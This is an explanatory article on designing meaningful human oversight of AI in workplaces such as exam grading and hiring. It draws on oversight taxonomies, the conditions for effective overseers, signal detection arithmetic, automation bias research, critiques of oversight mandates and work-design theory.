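# Designing meaningful human oversight of AI in the workplace: co-design studies and work-design theory

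## What human oversight of AI at work means

Human oversight of AI is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce its risks. This kind of oversight predates AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points to decades of research on it in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. It now extends to many more ordinary jobs. Employers give AI systems work such as grading exams, screening applicants or reading medical scans, and ask the people who used to do that work to oversee the results.

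A university tutor who used to grade exams might now check the points an AI model awards for each answer. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put experts from psychology and computer science in roughly this position in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The tutor is the overseer, which by definition means that somebody has assigned her the task. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight does not arise incidentally, so a colleague who happens to spot an absurd mark is not overseeing the AI.

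An intervention is any act by which the tutor changes an output, the system's behaviour or its use. She might correct one mark, halt the grading run, pass a doubtful answer to the lecturer, or report a pattern of errors so that developers retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues count all of these as interventions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, lists only overriding, suspending or disregarding an output in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). A tutor who disregards the machine's points and grades the answer herself has therefore also intervened.

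Oversight is effective when the overseer detects faulty or unfair outputs and responds appropriately. It is nominal when it exists on paper but cannot, or does not, change what the system does. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes a British case of oversight that could not do so. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

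Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. At a minimum, they expect an overseer to take over when the system fails. Catching the system's errors is harder, and the hardest level is what they call synergy, where the overseer corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone. A tutor who changes marks that were right, for example, can do harm. Many writers also use "meaningful" to describe oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, while the EDPS uses "meaningful" for involvement that goes beyond a formality and "effective" for a tangible result.

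Nominal and effective oversight can look the same from the outside. Johann Laux, who studies the law of AI oversight, described on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast an employer who appoints an overseer, hands her two sheets of paper on why bias and errors are bad, and marks the instruction requirement as met. To find out whether the instruction worked, he said, someone would have to test her afterwards, which is slow and costs money. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same range of options for checking compliance, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments.

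### Gates and switches

The usual terms for the overseer's relation to the machine are used inconsistently. People say "human in the loop" of a worker who labels training data, and also of a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting such cases causally, by asking whether the process would yield a decision if the person did nothing.

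Baum and Laux define a human in the loop as a person without whose contribution no run of a decision process can generate a decision. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human on the loop is outside the process, which generates decisions by default in every run, but in at least one possible run this person steps in and prevents, modifies or overrides the decision or the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

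The tutor is in the loop if the exams office cannot publish a mark until she signs it, and on the loop if the marks go out on Friday unless she objects. One line in the exam regulations can determine which role she has, even if the scripts and the screen are identical in both.

A single case can mislead about whether someone is in the loop or on it. When the tutor on the loop objects to a mark, the corrected mark depends on her as much as it would on a tutor in the loop. Baum and Laux therefore define the roles over all the default runs of a process. A person's role also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. In their example of a self-driving car, the same driver is in the loop for lane changes, which need her confirmation, and on the loop for the route, which the car chooses by itself unless she overrides it.

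How much someone on the loop can achieve depends a good deal on timing. In synchronous oversight, she watches the system as it runs and can step in at once. In asynchronous oversight, she reviews what it has already done, in daily logs or a weekly audit, and her corrections shape what it does later. The tutors in Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, did this by reading conversations that students had already had with an AI learning assistant. In anticipatory oversight, she sets limits in advance on what the system may do. For instance, the exam tutor might require the model to refer every answer within half a point of the pass mark to a person.

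Every designer limits what a system will do, but Baum and Laux don't count all designers as overseers. For them, anticipatory oversight concerns a particular deployment of a system already in service. Above all, the overseer must be able to observe how the system behaves and revise the limits, because a limit that nobody can revisit is just a design choice.

The tutor with a Friday deadline fits none of these descriptions perfectly, since she does not watch the model in real time, but it seems to matter more that she can still change this student's mark. Baum and Laux hold that only synchronous oversight can alter an individual decision, while the other two modes alter the process that produces decisions. On that reading, she is a synchronous overseer, though she has until Friday to act. The EDPS similarly considers real-time oversight the most consequential form because the person can act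 before the output takes effect. Faas and colleagues nevertheless expect periodic review of large volumes to become more common because it scales better.

### Whose judgment is it?

The tutor's position in the chain does not determine how she forms her opinion, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate dimension. In what they call complementary intelligence, the person and the system each form a view, and somebody then combines the two. For example, a judge reads a risk score but weighs it alongside the facts of the case and her own legal reasoning. In hybrid intelligence, the person uses the system to form her own view. For example, a surgeon wears a headset that overlays computed images on the patient's body, which lets her perceive tissue boundaries she could not otherwise see. The test for telling the two apart is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent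 means.

Most work falls somewhere between the two, and a person's position can shift over time. A tutor who reads the answer before seeing the machine's mark is on the complementary side. After two semesters of reading the model's explanations, she may have started to judge answers by the model's criteria, which would mean losing part of what made her useful. Faas and colleagues argue more generally that assessing a system requires judgment that is at least partly independent of it.

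People who are capable of independent judgment also do not always use it. Baum and Laux's model of complementary work is breast screening in which an AI flags abnormalities and a radiologist reviews the image. Yet the EDPS reports a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists could read mammograms unaided, but automation bias led them to accept the AI's output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* defines this bias as the tendency to over-rely on AI outputs.

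### Three hard cases

A clerk who must approve every output of a system, and always does, is in the loop, but Baum and Laux deny that this makes him an overseer. His record of approvals does not settle the question, because a careful clerk would also approve every output of a system that made no mistakes. One has to know what he would do with a bad output. The Durham police in England came close to this case with HART, a tool they deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This is a reason for worry rather than proof that oversight failed, because the EDPS does not report how many wrong recommendations officers let through. For such settings, it advises presuming automation, which means treating the tool as if it acted alone and designing oversight accordingly.

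An auditor who reads the logs a month after an AI system's decisions cannot stop them, but Baum and Laux still place her on the loop, as an asynchronous overseer, provided her findings can change how the system runs from then on. She qualifies because their definition includes the words "or the process itself". If nobody acts on her report, she is what Sterz and colleagues call a mere observer. An auditor who reopens an old case and has a student's mark corrected is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues list the reversal of faulty decisions among the forms of oversight, but in the 2026 taxonomy asynchronous work shapes only future behaviour, so correcting one past decision does not clearly fit.

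A manager who can switch an AI system off but never sees its outputs is causally on the loop, because she could stop the system. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary so as to substantially reduce the risks. The manager does not meet this definition, because she has no way of knowing when to intervene. Gaube and colleagues allow oversight to be spread over several people and levels, with one person correcting single outputs, another looking for trends across thousands, and a third checking compliance with rules. Together, the manager and an alert analyst who watches the outputs and can contact her might oversee the system quite well.

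That definition is stricter than common usage, in which anyone assigned to oversee an AI system is an overseer. Under the strict definition, "nominal oversight" is not oversight. Keeping the looser sense is useful in practice because it provides a term for people who have the role but lack the means to carry it out.

### Is a required approval oversight?

Baum and Laux hold that oversight is always a role on the loop, so a required approval, such as the rubber-stamping clerk's, is not in itself oversight. They reason that anyone who must act for the process to work is in effect part of it, and an overseer needs some distance from what they oversee. They also see this confusion between approval and oversight in law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a perfunctory signature can seem enough to comply. The EU's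 AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and in their view a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a signature does.

The AI Act poses a problem for this view. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, includes a rule for remote biometric identification, which is software that recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Outside some exempted police and border uses, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule is a gate, yet the Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, calls it an "enhanced human oversight requirement", and one of the two people may be the system's operator. Baum and Laux can answer that they never set out to explain the Act's terms. Researchers also disagree on the terms. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*,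 Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) count trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end and extended back-and-forth all as human-in-the-loop setups. They model these setups on oracle machines, idealised computers that can put questions to an outside source. In the first setup the machine finishes without needing an answer, in the second it asks once and returns the answer as its result, and in the third it can keep asking and work with the replies.

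A more basic difficulty is that some gatekeepers are careful. A tutor who must sign every mark, and who reads every answer before signing, catches errors and prevents harm. Rubber-stamping shows that required approval is not enough for oversight, but it does not show that required approval cannot be oversight. As Baum and Laux acknowledge, people on the loop fail too, because watching a process without taking part in it demands constant vigilance and offers little to keep a person engaged.

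They reply that one person can be part of the process when she signs and an overseer when she looks critically at the whole. Gaube and colleagues, whose co-authors include both Baum and Laux, likewise describe a radiologist who both uses and oversees a diagnostic system. This works in practice, but it strains the definitions. Nobody can be both for the same process, because being on the loop presupposes that the process produces decisions without her. To call the careful tutor an overseer, one has to treat the model's proposing a mark, which happens without her, as a separate process from the university's issuing it, which does not. Whether she is an overseer then depends as much on how the process is divided as on what she does.

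An employer who requires a signature has shown where a person fits into the process, but not yet whether she would catch a wrong mark. Where the same person must both operate and oversee the tool, Baum and Laux sensibly recommend adding an independent overseer at another level and designing the tool to reveal disagreements between the operator and an independent benchmark.

### Overseeing an AI, being managed by one

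The tutor has authority over a system that does her former task, and her job is to check it. A courier whose app assigns his jobs and rates his performance is instead subject to the system's decisions and has no authority to oversee it. This arrangement is usually called algorithmic management. Someone else may be responsible for overseeing the app. *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (Baldini, 2025) lists the EU's Platform Workers Directive among the laws that mandate human oversight. A worker can also be in both positions. If the university installs software that times the tutor and flags her when she falls behind, she oversees one system while another monitors her, and the time pressure gives her a reason to do her checks badly. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs.

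### Co-design and work design

In co-design, the people who will do a task or use a tool help to design it. For oversight, that means the tutor has a say in what her screen shows, which marks she checks and how she reports a fault, ideally before the system is built. In a typical workshop, participants try the task, discuss what went wrong and then sketch something better, often on paper. Co-design is attractive because participants know the work, though they may know less about how AI systems fail or how they will feel after checking a thousand scripts.

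Work design is a topic in organisational psychology, and Faas and colleagues adopt a definition of it as "the content and organization of one's work tasks, activities, relationships, and responsibilities". Two tutors with the same software and power to override it can have very different jobs in this sense. One might check forty answers in a morning, discuss the odd ones with a colleague and learn what happened to her corrections, while the other checks four hundred alone and never learns what happened to the corrections. Work-design researchers study how such differences affect motivation, attention and performance.

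## What an overseer needs to be effective

A tutor who is allowed to override an AI grader can still let a wrong mark through because she doesn't know it is wrong, is too tired to look, or doesn't care. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and claim that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

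Causal power is the ability to sufficiently influence the system, its outputs or their effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. An overseer has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through. Her intentions are fitting if they suit the role, so she must want to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests.

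### Taking the conditions away

Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring system that makes a good test case. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part transcribes the answers. Another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio garbles the transcript, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and a garbled transcript can lower the score. A hiring manager decides whom to invite and may ignore the score. For example, an applicant with good answers but a bad microphone might score 38, and the manager could still invite them.

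A manager without causal power can only watch, for example when the software emails a rejection to everyone below 40 before she opens the list. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a "reconsider" button that sends messages nobody reads.

Without epistemic access, the overseer has a working button but sees only a score of 38, not the transcript or the sound quality. To her, this applicant looks like any other weak one.

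An overseer's self-control can fail through ordinary inattention. She may have the transcript on her screen but, on her two-hundredth file of the day, look at it without taking it in. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

She might instead notice the garbled transcript and be able to fix the problem in a minute, but leave it because her boss judges her on how fast she fills posts, in which case her intentions no longer fit the role. Sterz and colleagues describe a related conflict in which an HR manager must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness, but can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable.

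Removing any one of the four conditions lets the error through, which is some evidence that each is necessary. Still, people sometimes prevent harm without meeting all four. A manager who overrides scores at random to feel needed will occasionally rescue the applicant with the bad microphone. Sterz and colleagues can call this luck, since they are concerned with reducing risk reliably, and in their informal statement of the idea they claim only that people "usually" need the conditions. A manager who gets a bonus for each error she finds, and cares nothing for the applicants, is harder to classify. She intends to find errors, so her intentions may fit well enough, but the bonus also gives her a reason to flag sound scores.

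Whether the four conditions are jointly sufficient depends on how much the word "sufficient" requires in their definitions. If someone knows of a risk, knows which action would avert it, and both can and wants to take that action, she will avert the risk, barring accidents. The claim that the conditions are jointly sufficient is therefore close to true by definition, and the difficulty is finding out whether a real person knows enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for her context. They leave competence off the list because, in their view, it works through the other conditions.

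### What the employer can change

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer and match each to the conditions it usually affects. In the table, a minus sign marks a hindrance.

| Condition | Technical design | The individual | Work environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Intervention options, adaptable system | Training, domain expertise | Time pressure (−) |
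| Epistemic access | Adaptable and understandable system, interpretable inputs and outputs, preselection of outputs to review | Training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, motivation, exhaustion (−), automation bias (−) | Job design, independent thinking, accountability, time pressure (−) |
| Self-control | None listed | Training, conscientiousness, motivation, exhaustion (−), automation bias (−) | Job design, accountability |
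| Fitting intentions | None listed | Training, conscientiousness, motivation, exhaustion (−), automation bias (−) | Job design, accountability (+/−), role conflict (−) |

No software feature on the list supports self-control or fitting intentions, so an employer who responds to every missed error by buying a better dashboard may be fixing the wrong thing. The mapping probably separates software from self-control too neatly, since a screen that demands a click every four seconds would wear anyone down, and Sterz and colleagues say that parts of it need considerable empirical research. But it does explain why the quality of the job matters, since a badly designed job can weaken both attention and intentions.

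Accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight. A manager who expects to explain her decisions may look harder at each score, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a bad score stand. Independent thinking depends partly on when she sees the score. A manager who sees it first tends to notice whatever fits it, so Sterz and colleagues mention showing it to her only after she has formed her own view.

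The EU's AI Act covers the conditions unevenly. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, and override or stop it. Sterz and colleagues match understanding and interpretation to epistemic access, and the ability to override or stop the system to causal power and self-control. They find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law is about what people do rather than why. They also point out that Article 14(4) does not mention understanding the system's inputs, which is where the problem in the hiring case starts.

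### Several people, one arrangement

In the hiring case, there may be nobody who meets all four conditions for every kind of error. The manager can overturn one applicant's rejection, but she cannot see that scores for non-native speakers have fallen across a year's applications. A technician can see this decline on a dashboard but is in no position to judge a particular applicant.

Gaube and colleagues describe the whole oversight arrangement as well as the individual overseer. They separate a task layer, in which people and AI do the work, from an oversight layer, which they divide into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In their hiring example, the manager handles individual applicants, using a tool that warns her of poor audio and transcription errors. The technician monitors benchmarks and fairness measures for groups of applicants. A compliance officer decides whether a reported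 problem is a fairness issue. The manager can disregard a score, and the other two can stop the scoring. All three follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and each can alert the others.

The framework also breaks the conditions into smaller questions. For epistemic access, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. For interventions, they ask whether the intervention is feasible and whether the overseer is able to act, which includes her authority, skill, willingness and coordination with others.

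Considering feasibility can change whether an overseer is judged able to intervene. Suppose a compliance officer is allowed to stop the scoring at any time but never does, because stopping would hold up 400 applications and infuriate the board. For Sterz and colleagues, she still has causal power, because an unattractive option is still a real one. Gaube and colleagues count effort, delay and economic cost among the factors that determine whether an intervention is viable at all. An employer using their list would have to ask what difficulties a person would face for stopping the system.

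Spreading the work over several people can diffuse responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the hiring case, they found a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave the checking to the other. The template also leaves the decision to intervene largely to each person's training and discretion. Gaube and colleagues have applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which shows that people can use it to think through a design, but they haven't tested whether overseers then catch more errors.

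### Hits and false alarms

An overseer with good information can still be bad at telling wrong outputs from right ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to study this problem. The theory describes how people decide from noisy evidence whether something, such as a faint tone or a tumour, is present.

Every output gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look worse than some wrong ones. She flags whatever exceeds her threshold. Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she flags. If the impressions for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, her sensitivity is

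d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity is how well she can tell the two groups apart. Her threshold is a separate matter and reflects what the theory calls response bias, meaning how readily she flags anything.

Suppose the hiring system makes 1,000 recommendations to invite or reject, and 50 are wrong. A manager with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 catches 35 of the 50 errors and also flags 95 of the 950 correct recommendations. Her d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. Then her boss complains about the false alarms, and she starts to need stronger evidence before she flags a recommendation, without getting better or worse at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. If her hit rate drops to 0.5, her false-alarm rate drops to about 0.035.

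| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 50 | 35 | 25 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 25 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 950 | 95 | about 34 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | just over 40% |

The looser threshold catches ten more errors but produces about 61 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed error is more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm.

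The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the manager flags a recommendation. If a colleague takes a second look, the false alarm wastes a few minutes. If the manager reverses every recommendation she flags, each false alarm creates a new error. The system's 50 errors then become 110 at the looser threshold and about 59 at the stricter one, both worse than if she had not intervened. Even with the best possible threshold, someone with a d′ of 1.8 who reversed whatever she flagged would only reduce the 50 errors to about 44. This is why Gaube and colleagues' highest level of effectiveness, at which person and system together beat either alone, is hard to reach when the system is already right 95% of the time.

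Telling the manager to be more careful may only move her threshold for flagging recommendations, but showing her the audio quality might raise her sensitivity. With a d′ of 2.5, she could catch the same 35 errors while mistakenly flagging only about 23 correct recommendations. Langer and colleagues sort the influences on sensitivity and response bias into features of the task, the system and the person. An employer can use these categories to look for causes when hit rates are low.

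### Wrong by what standard?

This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which 50 recommendations are wrong. An overseer can check a transcript by listening to the recording, but Langer and colleagues point out that judging fairness first requires choosing a standard. An employer might call a recommendation unfair only if two equally qualified people got different ones, or might also object when the system invites far fewer women than men.

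The choice of standard changes how good the overseer appears to be. Suppose a broader standard reclassifies 50 correct recommendations as errors, and the manager had flagged five of them. She has now caught 40 of 100 errors and flagged 90 of 900 correct recommendations. Her hit rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and her d′ from 1.8 to about 1.0, although she made the same decisions. Two managers working to different standards would count some of each other's hits as false alarms.

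Some kinds of unfairness also do not show up in a single case. Gaube and colleagues assign the job of checking group fairness to people who review aggregate data, because a manager looking at one rejected woman cannot tell whether the system rejects women too often.

### How overseers fail

The best-documented failure is automation bias, which can lead an overseer to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or to do nothing because no alert appeared.

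The bias is worst with reliable systems. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right, and that people develop what psychologists call learned carelessness when nothing bad happens for a while. In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) conclude from human factors research that checking for errors after the fact fails when systems are highly reliable, because people become complacent.

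The signal detection example helps explain why. If the vendor improves the hiring system until only five recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, a manager with the same hit and false-alarm rates catches three or four errors and flags about 100 correct recommendations. Most people would stop flagging if only roughly one flag in thirty was right.

Training and explanations help overseers less than one might hope. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practising on a system's errors can help people spot such errors later. But researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

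People can also absorb an AI system's biases even when they ignore it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment on this at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. Each also received money that tripled in value and chose how much to give back, which stood in for repaying a loan.

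The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. 460 worked without AI, 474 with a fair AI and 477 with a generic one. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

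The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following its recommendations. The advice still influenced them. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The discriminatory AI favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, and the professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with AI as without it.

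Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The distinction matters little to a rejected applicant, because the professionals discarded much of the advice and still ended up with the generic AI's bias against women.

The experiment is better evidence about people who are free to overrule an AI than about people whose job is to catch its discrimination. These professionals had causal power, and the warning gave them some epistemic access. They had less reason to want fairness, because they earned money by picking good performers and nobody had made them responsible for preventing discrimination. In later interviews and workshops, the 13 who took part put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the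 AI. An employer who wants overseers to prevent discrimination should probably not base their pay solely on other goals.

### Should anyone rely on human oversight?

Ben Green (2021), then at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that legislators require oversight that people cannot provide. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can reliably oversee algorithms, but Green finds that the vast majority of research contradicts this.

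His evidence includes cases where people trusted algorithms too much and cases where they wrongly overrode them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

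Green then argues that ineffective oversight itself does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when people objected, described it as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that staff must often override it, they should improve it or stop using it. Oversight also moves the blame for failures from those who chose the system to those who operate it.

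He would replace the general requirement with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the problems with human oversight do not justify abandoning it. They read the research as mixed, and a case that Green also acknowledges supports them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk. Sterz and colleagues add that effective oversight has to be defined before anyone can judge whether oversight works. That is fair, but a good definition does not improve how well people oversee a system.

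Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. His evidence therefore concerns real-time oversight and largely doesn't cover the technician who finds a pattern across thousands of cases and has the system retrained. His proposal is closer to Gaube and colleagues' wider layers of oversight than the word "flaws" in his title might suggest, though he also wants the public to have a say.

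Green considers it an open empirical question how far better design could help. He sees promise in having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, but he doubts that any design could fully solve the problem. Organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask the same people to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. This objection is strong where the person and the machine work from the same information, but weaker where the overseer has information that the system lacks. The hiring manager may generally judge applicants less well than the system does and still be able to hear that a microphone is broken.

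The replies are weaker on Green's second point. Even if some overseers do well, a law that accepts oversight without evidence lets an organisation deploy a system before anyone knows whether its own overseers do. European regulators now partly agree with him. The EDPS (2025) warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. For the hiring system, the evidence Green asks for would include a trial before launch to test whether managers with the audio warning catch more garbled transcripts than managers without it, and to count how many valid scores they overturn.

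## Why the design of the overseer's job matters

A trial of the audio warning might take an afternoon, but the hiring manager would then work with it for years. By the second year she may have stopped opening the transcripts, even though the warning and the override button still work. Work-design researchers would look for the cause in her job as well as in her software.

The argument is that effective oversight needs sustained attention and the will to intervene, and that both depend partly on whether the work meets certain psychological needs. The design of the job affects whether it does, so a badly designed job can cause oversight to fail. Faas and colleagues argue along these lines when they connect work design to the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. Most of the theory behind the argument is decades old, and it supports some steps much better than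 others.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the work left to people after engineers automated an industrial process. Her examples came mainly from process plants, with some from flight decks. She observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. These tasks usually include dealing with breakdowns, so a more advanced system may depend more on the operator than a simpler one does.

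Monitoring is another of these tasks. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person can watch a source for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when it is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

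Staying awake would not be enough for the operator to check the system properly. Before Green, Bainbridge objected that organisations ask people to check a system that decides better than they do, and called this an impossible task. The operator cannot verify in real time that a fast machine is following its rules, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The exam tutor is somewhat better off, because a written answer does not change while she reads it and she can compare it with a marking scheme.

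Bainbridge described the job of monitoring an automated process as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or keep the skills it requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a preliminary study of control rooms in which operators felt a greater sense of achievement when they had varied activities and a process they could control.

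The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, so it does not apply to every overseer. A tutor with forty answers to read has something to do every minute, but she becomes more like Bainbridge's operator as the AI grader improves and errors become rare.

AI projects can produce the same kind of job. Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler (2025), in *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that many systems divide the work by what is technically feasible, leaving people with "left-over" roles such as monitoring or handling exceptions. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), engineers use the usual remedies of training, procedures and design to control the variability of human performance, but few of these measures would work without that variability.

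An employer does not have to give people just the tasks left over after automation. Parker (2014), in *Beyond motivation*, defines sociotechnical systems theory as the idea that designers of work should optimise its technical and social aspects together. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*, Parker and Knight cite Parker and Grote's 2022 article on automation, algorithms and work design, and say that attention to work design is crucial if companies want the full benefit of a new technology without harming workers. With an AI grader, for example, the exams office still chooses, even if it doesn't notice, whether tutors check every mark or only the borderline ones, and whether they work alone or in pairs.

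Parker and Knight describe a mining company that chose badly. It introduced fully automated trains, which operators ran from thousands of kilometres away, and kept more than 500 drivers in case the technology failed. The technology rarely failed, so the drivers mostly did low-skill work such as polishing the trains. In a survey, over half were dissatisfied with their jobs, more than a third felt bored at least half the time, and a third intended to look for another employer within a year or two. The drivers weren't sure which tasks they were allowed to do, and supervisors watched them closely even when they changed a light bulb. The company has since let drivers train recruits and rotate between ports.

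These drivers were a reserve rather than overseers, and the survey measured how they felt, not how well they handled a breakdown. It still shows how far a skilled job can decline while its title and headcount stay the same.

### A score for motivating work

Bainbridge explained why monitoring is hard to do well. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, had earlier tried to explain why people in some jobs keep making an effort without close supervision. They tested their job characteristics model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations and reported that the results supported it.

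In their account, a person feels good when she learns that she personally has done well at something she cares about. The feeling rewards her effort, so she tries again. Three psychological states keep this cycle going: she finds the work meaningful, she feels responsible for how it turns out, and she knows the results. A tutor who never finds out how well she is doing is unlikely to feel this reward, however much she cares about the students.

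Hackman and Oldham traced these states to five characteristics of the job. The table adds invented ratings, from 1 to 7, for a tutor who grades exams herself and one who oversees an AI grader.

| Characteristic | Meaning | State it supports | Grader | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job draws on a range of skills | Meaningfulness | 5 | 2 |
| Task identity | She does a whole piece of work from beginning to end | Meaningfulness | 6 | 2 |
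| Task significance | The work has a real effect on other people | Meaningfulness | 6 | 5 |
| Autonomy | She decides when and how to do the work | Responsibility | 6 | 3 |
| Feedback | Doing the work shows her how well she does it | Knowledge of results | 5 | 2 |

The motivating potential score combines the five ratings into one number:

score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

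The grader's job scores 17/3 × 6 × 5 = 170 and the overseer's scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, out of a possible 343. In this example the marks matter to students almost as much as before, so significance barely drops, and the score falls mainly because the other four ratings are lower.

The multiplication reflects the idea that motivation needs all three states at once, so a meaningful job without feedback still scores poorly. Critics have long argued that adding up the five ratings often predicts how people respond to their jobs just as well. With addition, the grader's job scores 28 and the overseer's 14. The overseer's job still scores much lower, but the drop is half rather than nearly nine-tenths.

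The choice of formula also affects what an employer would fix first. Suppose the exams office can raise one of the overseer's ratings by three points. Better feedback would raise her score from 18 to 45, while more skill variety would raise it only to 24. If the ratings are simply added, either change raises her score from 14 to 17. If the criticism is right, an employer can reasonably use the score to notice that a job has become poor, but it is a weak basis for deciding what to fix first.

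Feedback is also a concern because a wrong mark that the tutor misses looks to her like a right one, so she learns very little about her failures from the work itself. She may hear about a missed error if a student appeals, but a student whose mark is too high is unlikely to. Someone has to deliberately give her this information, for instance by having a second tutor re-mark a sample. Bainbridge considered a cruder method, artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, but thought it a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system.

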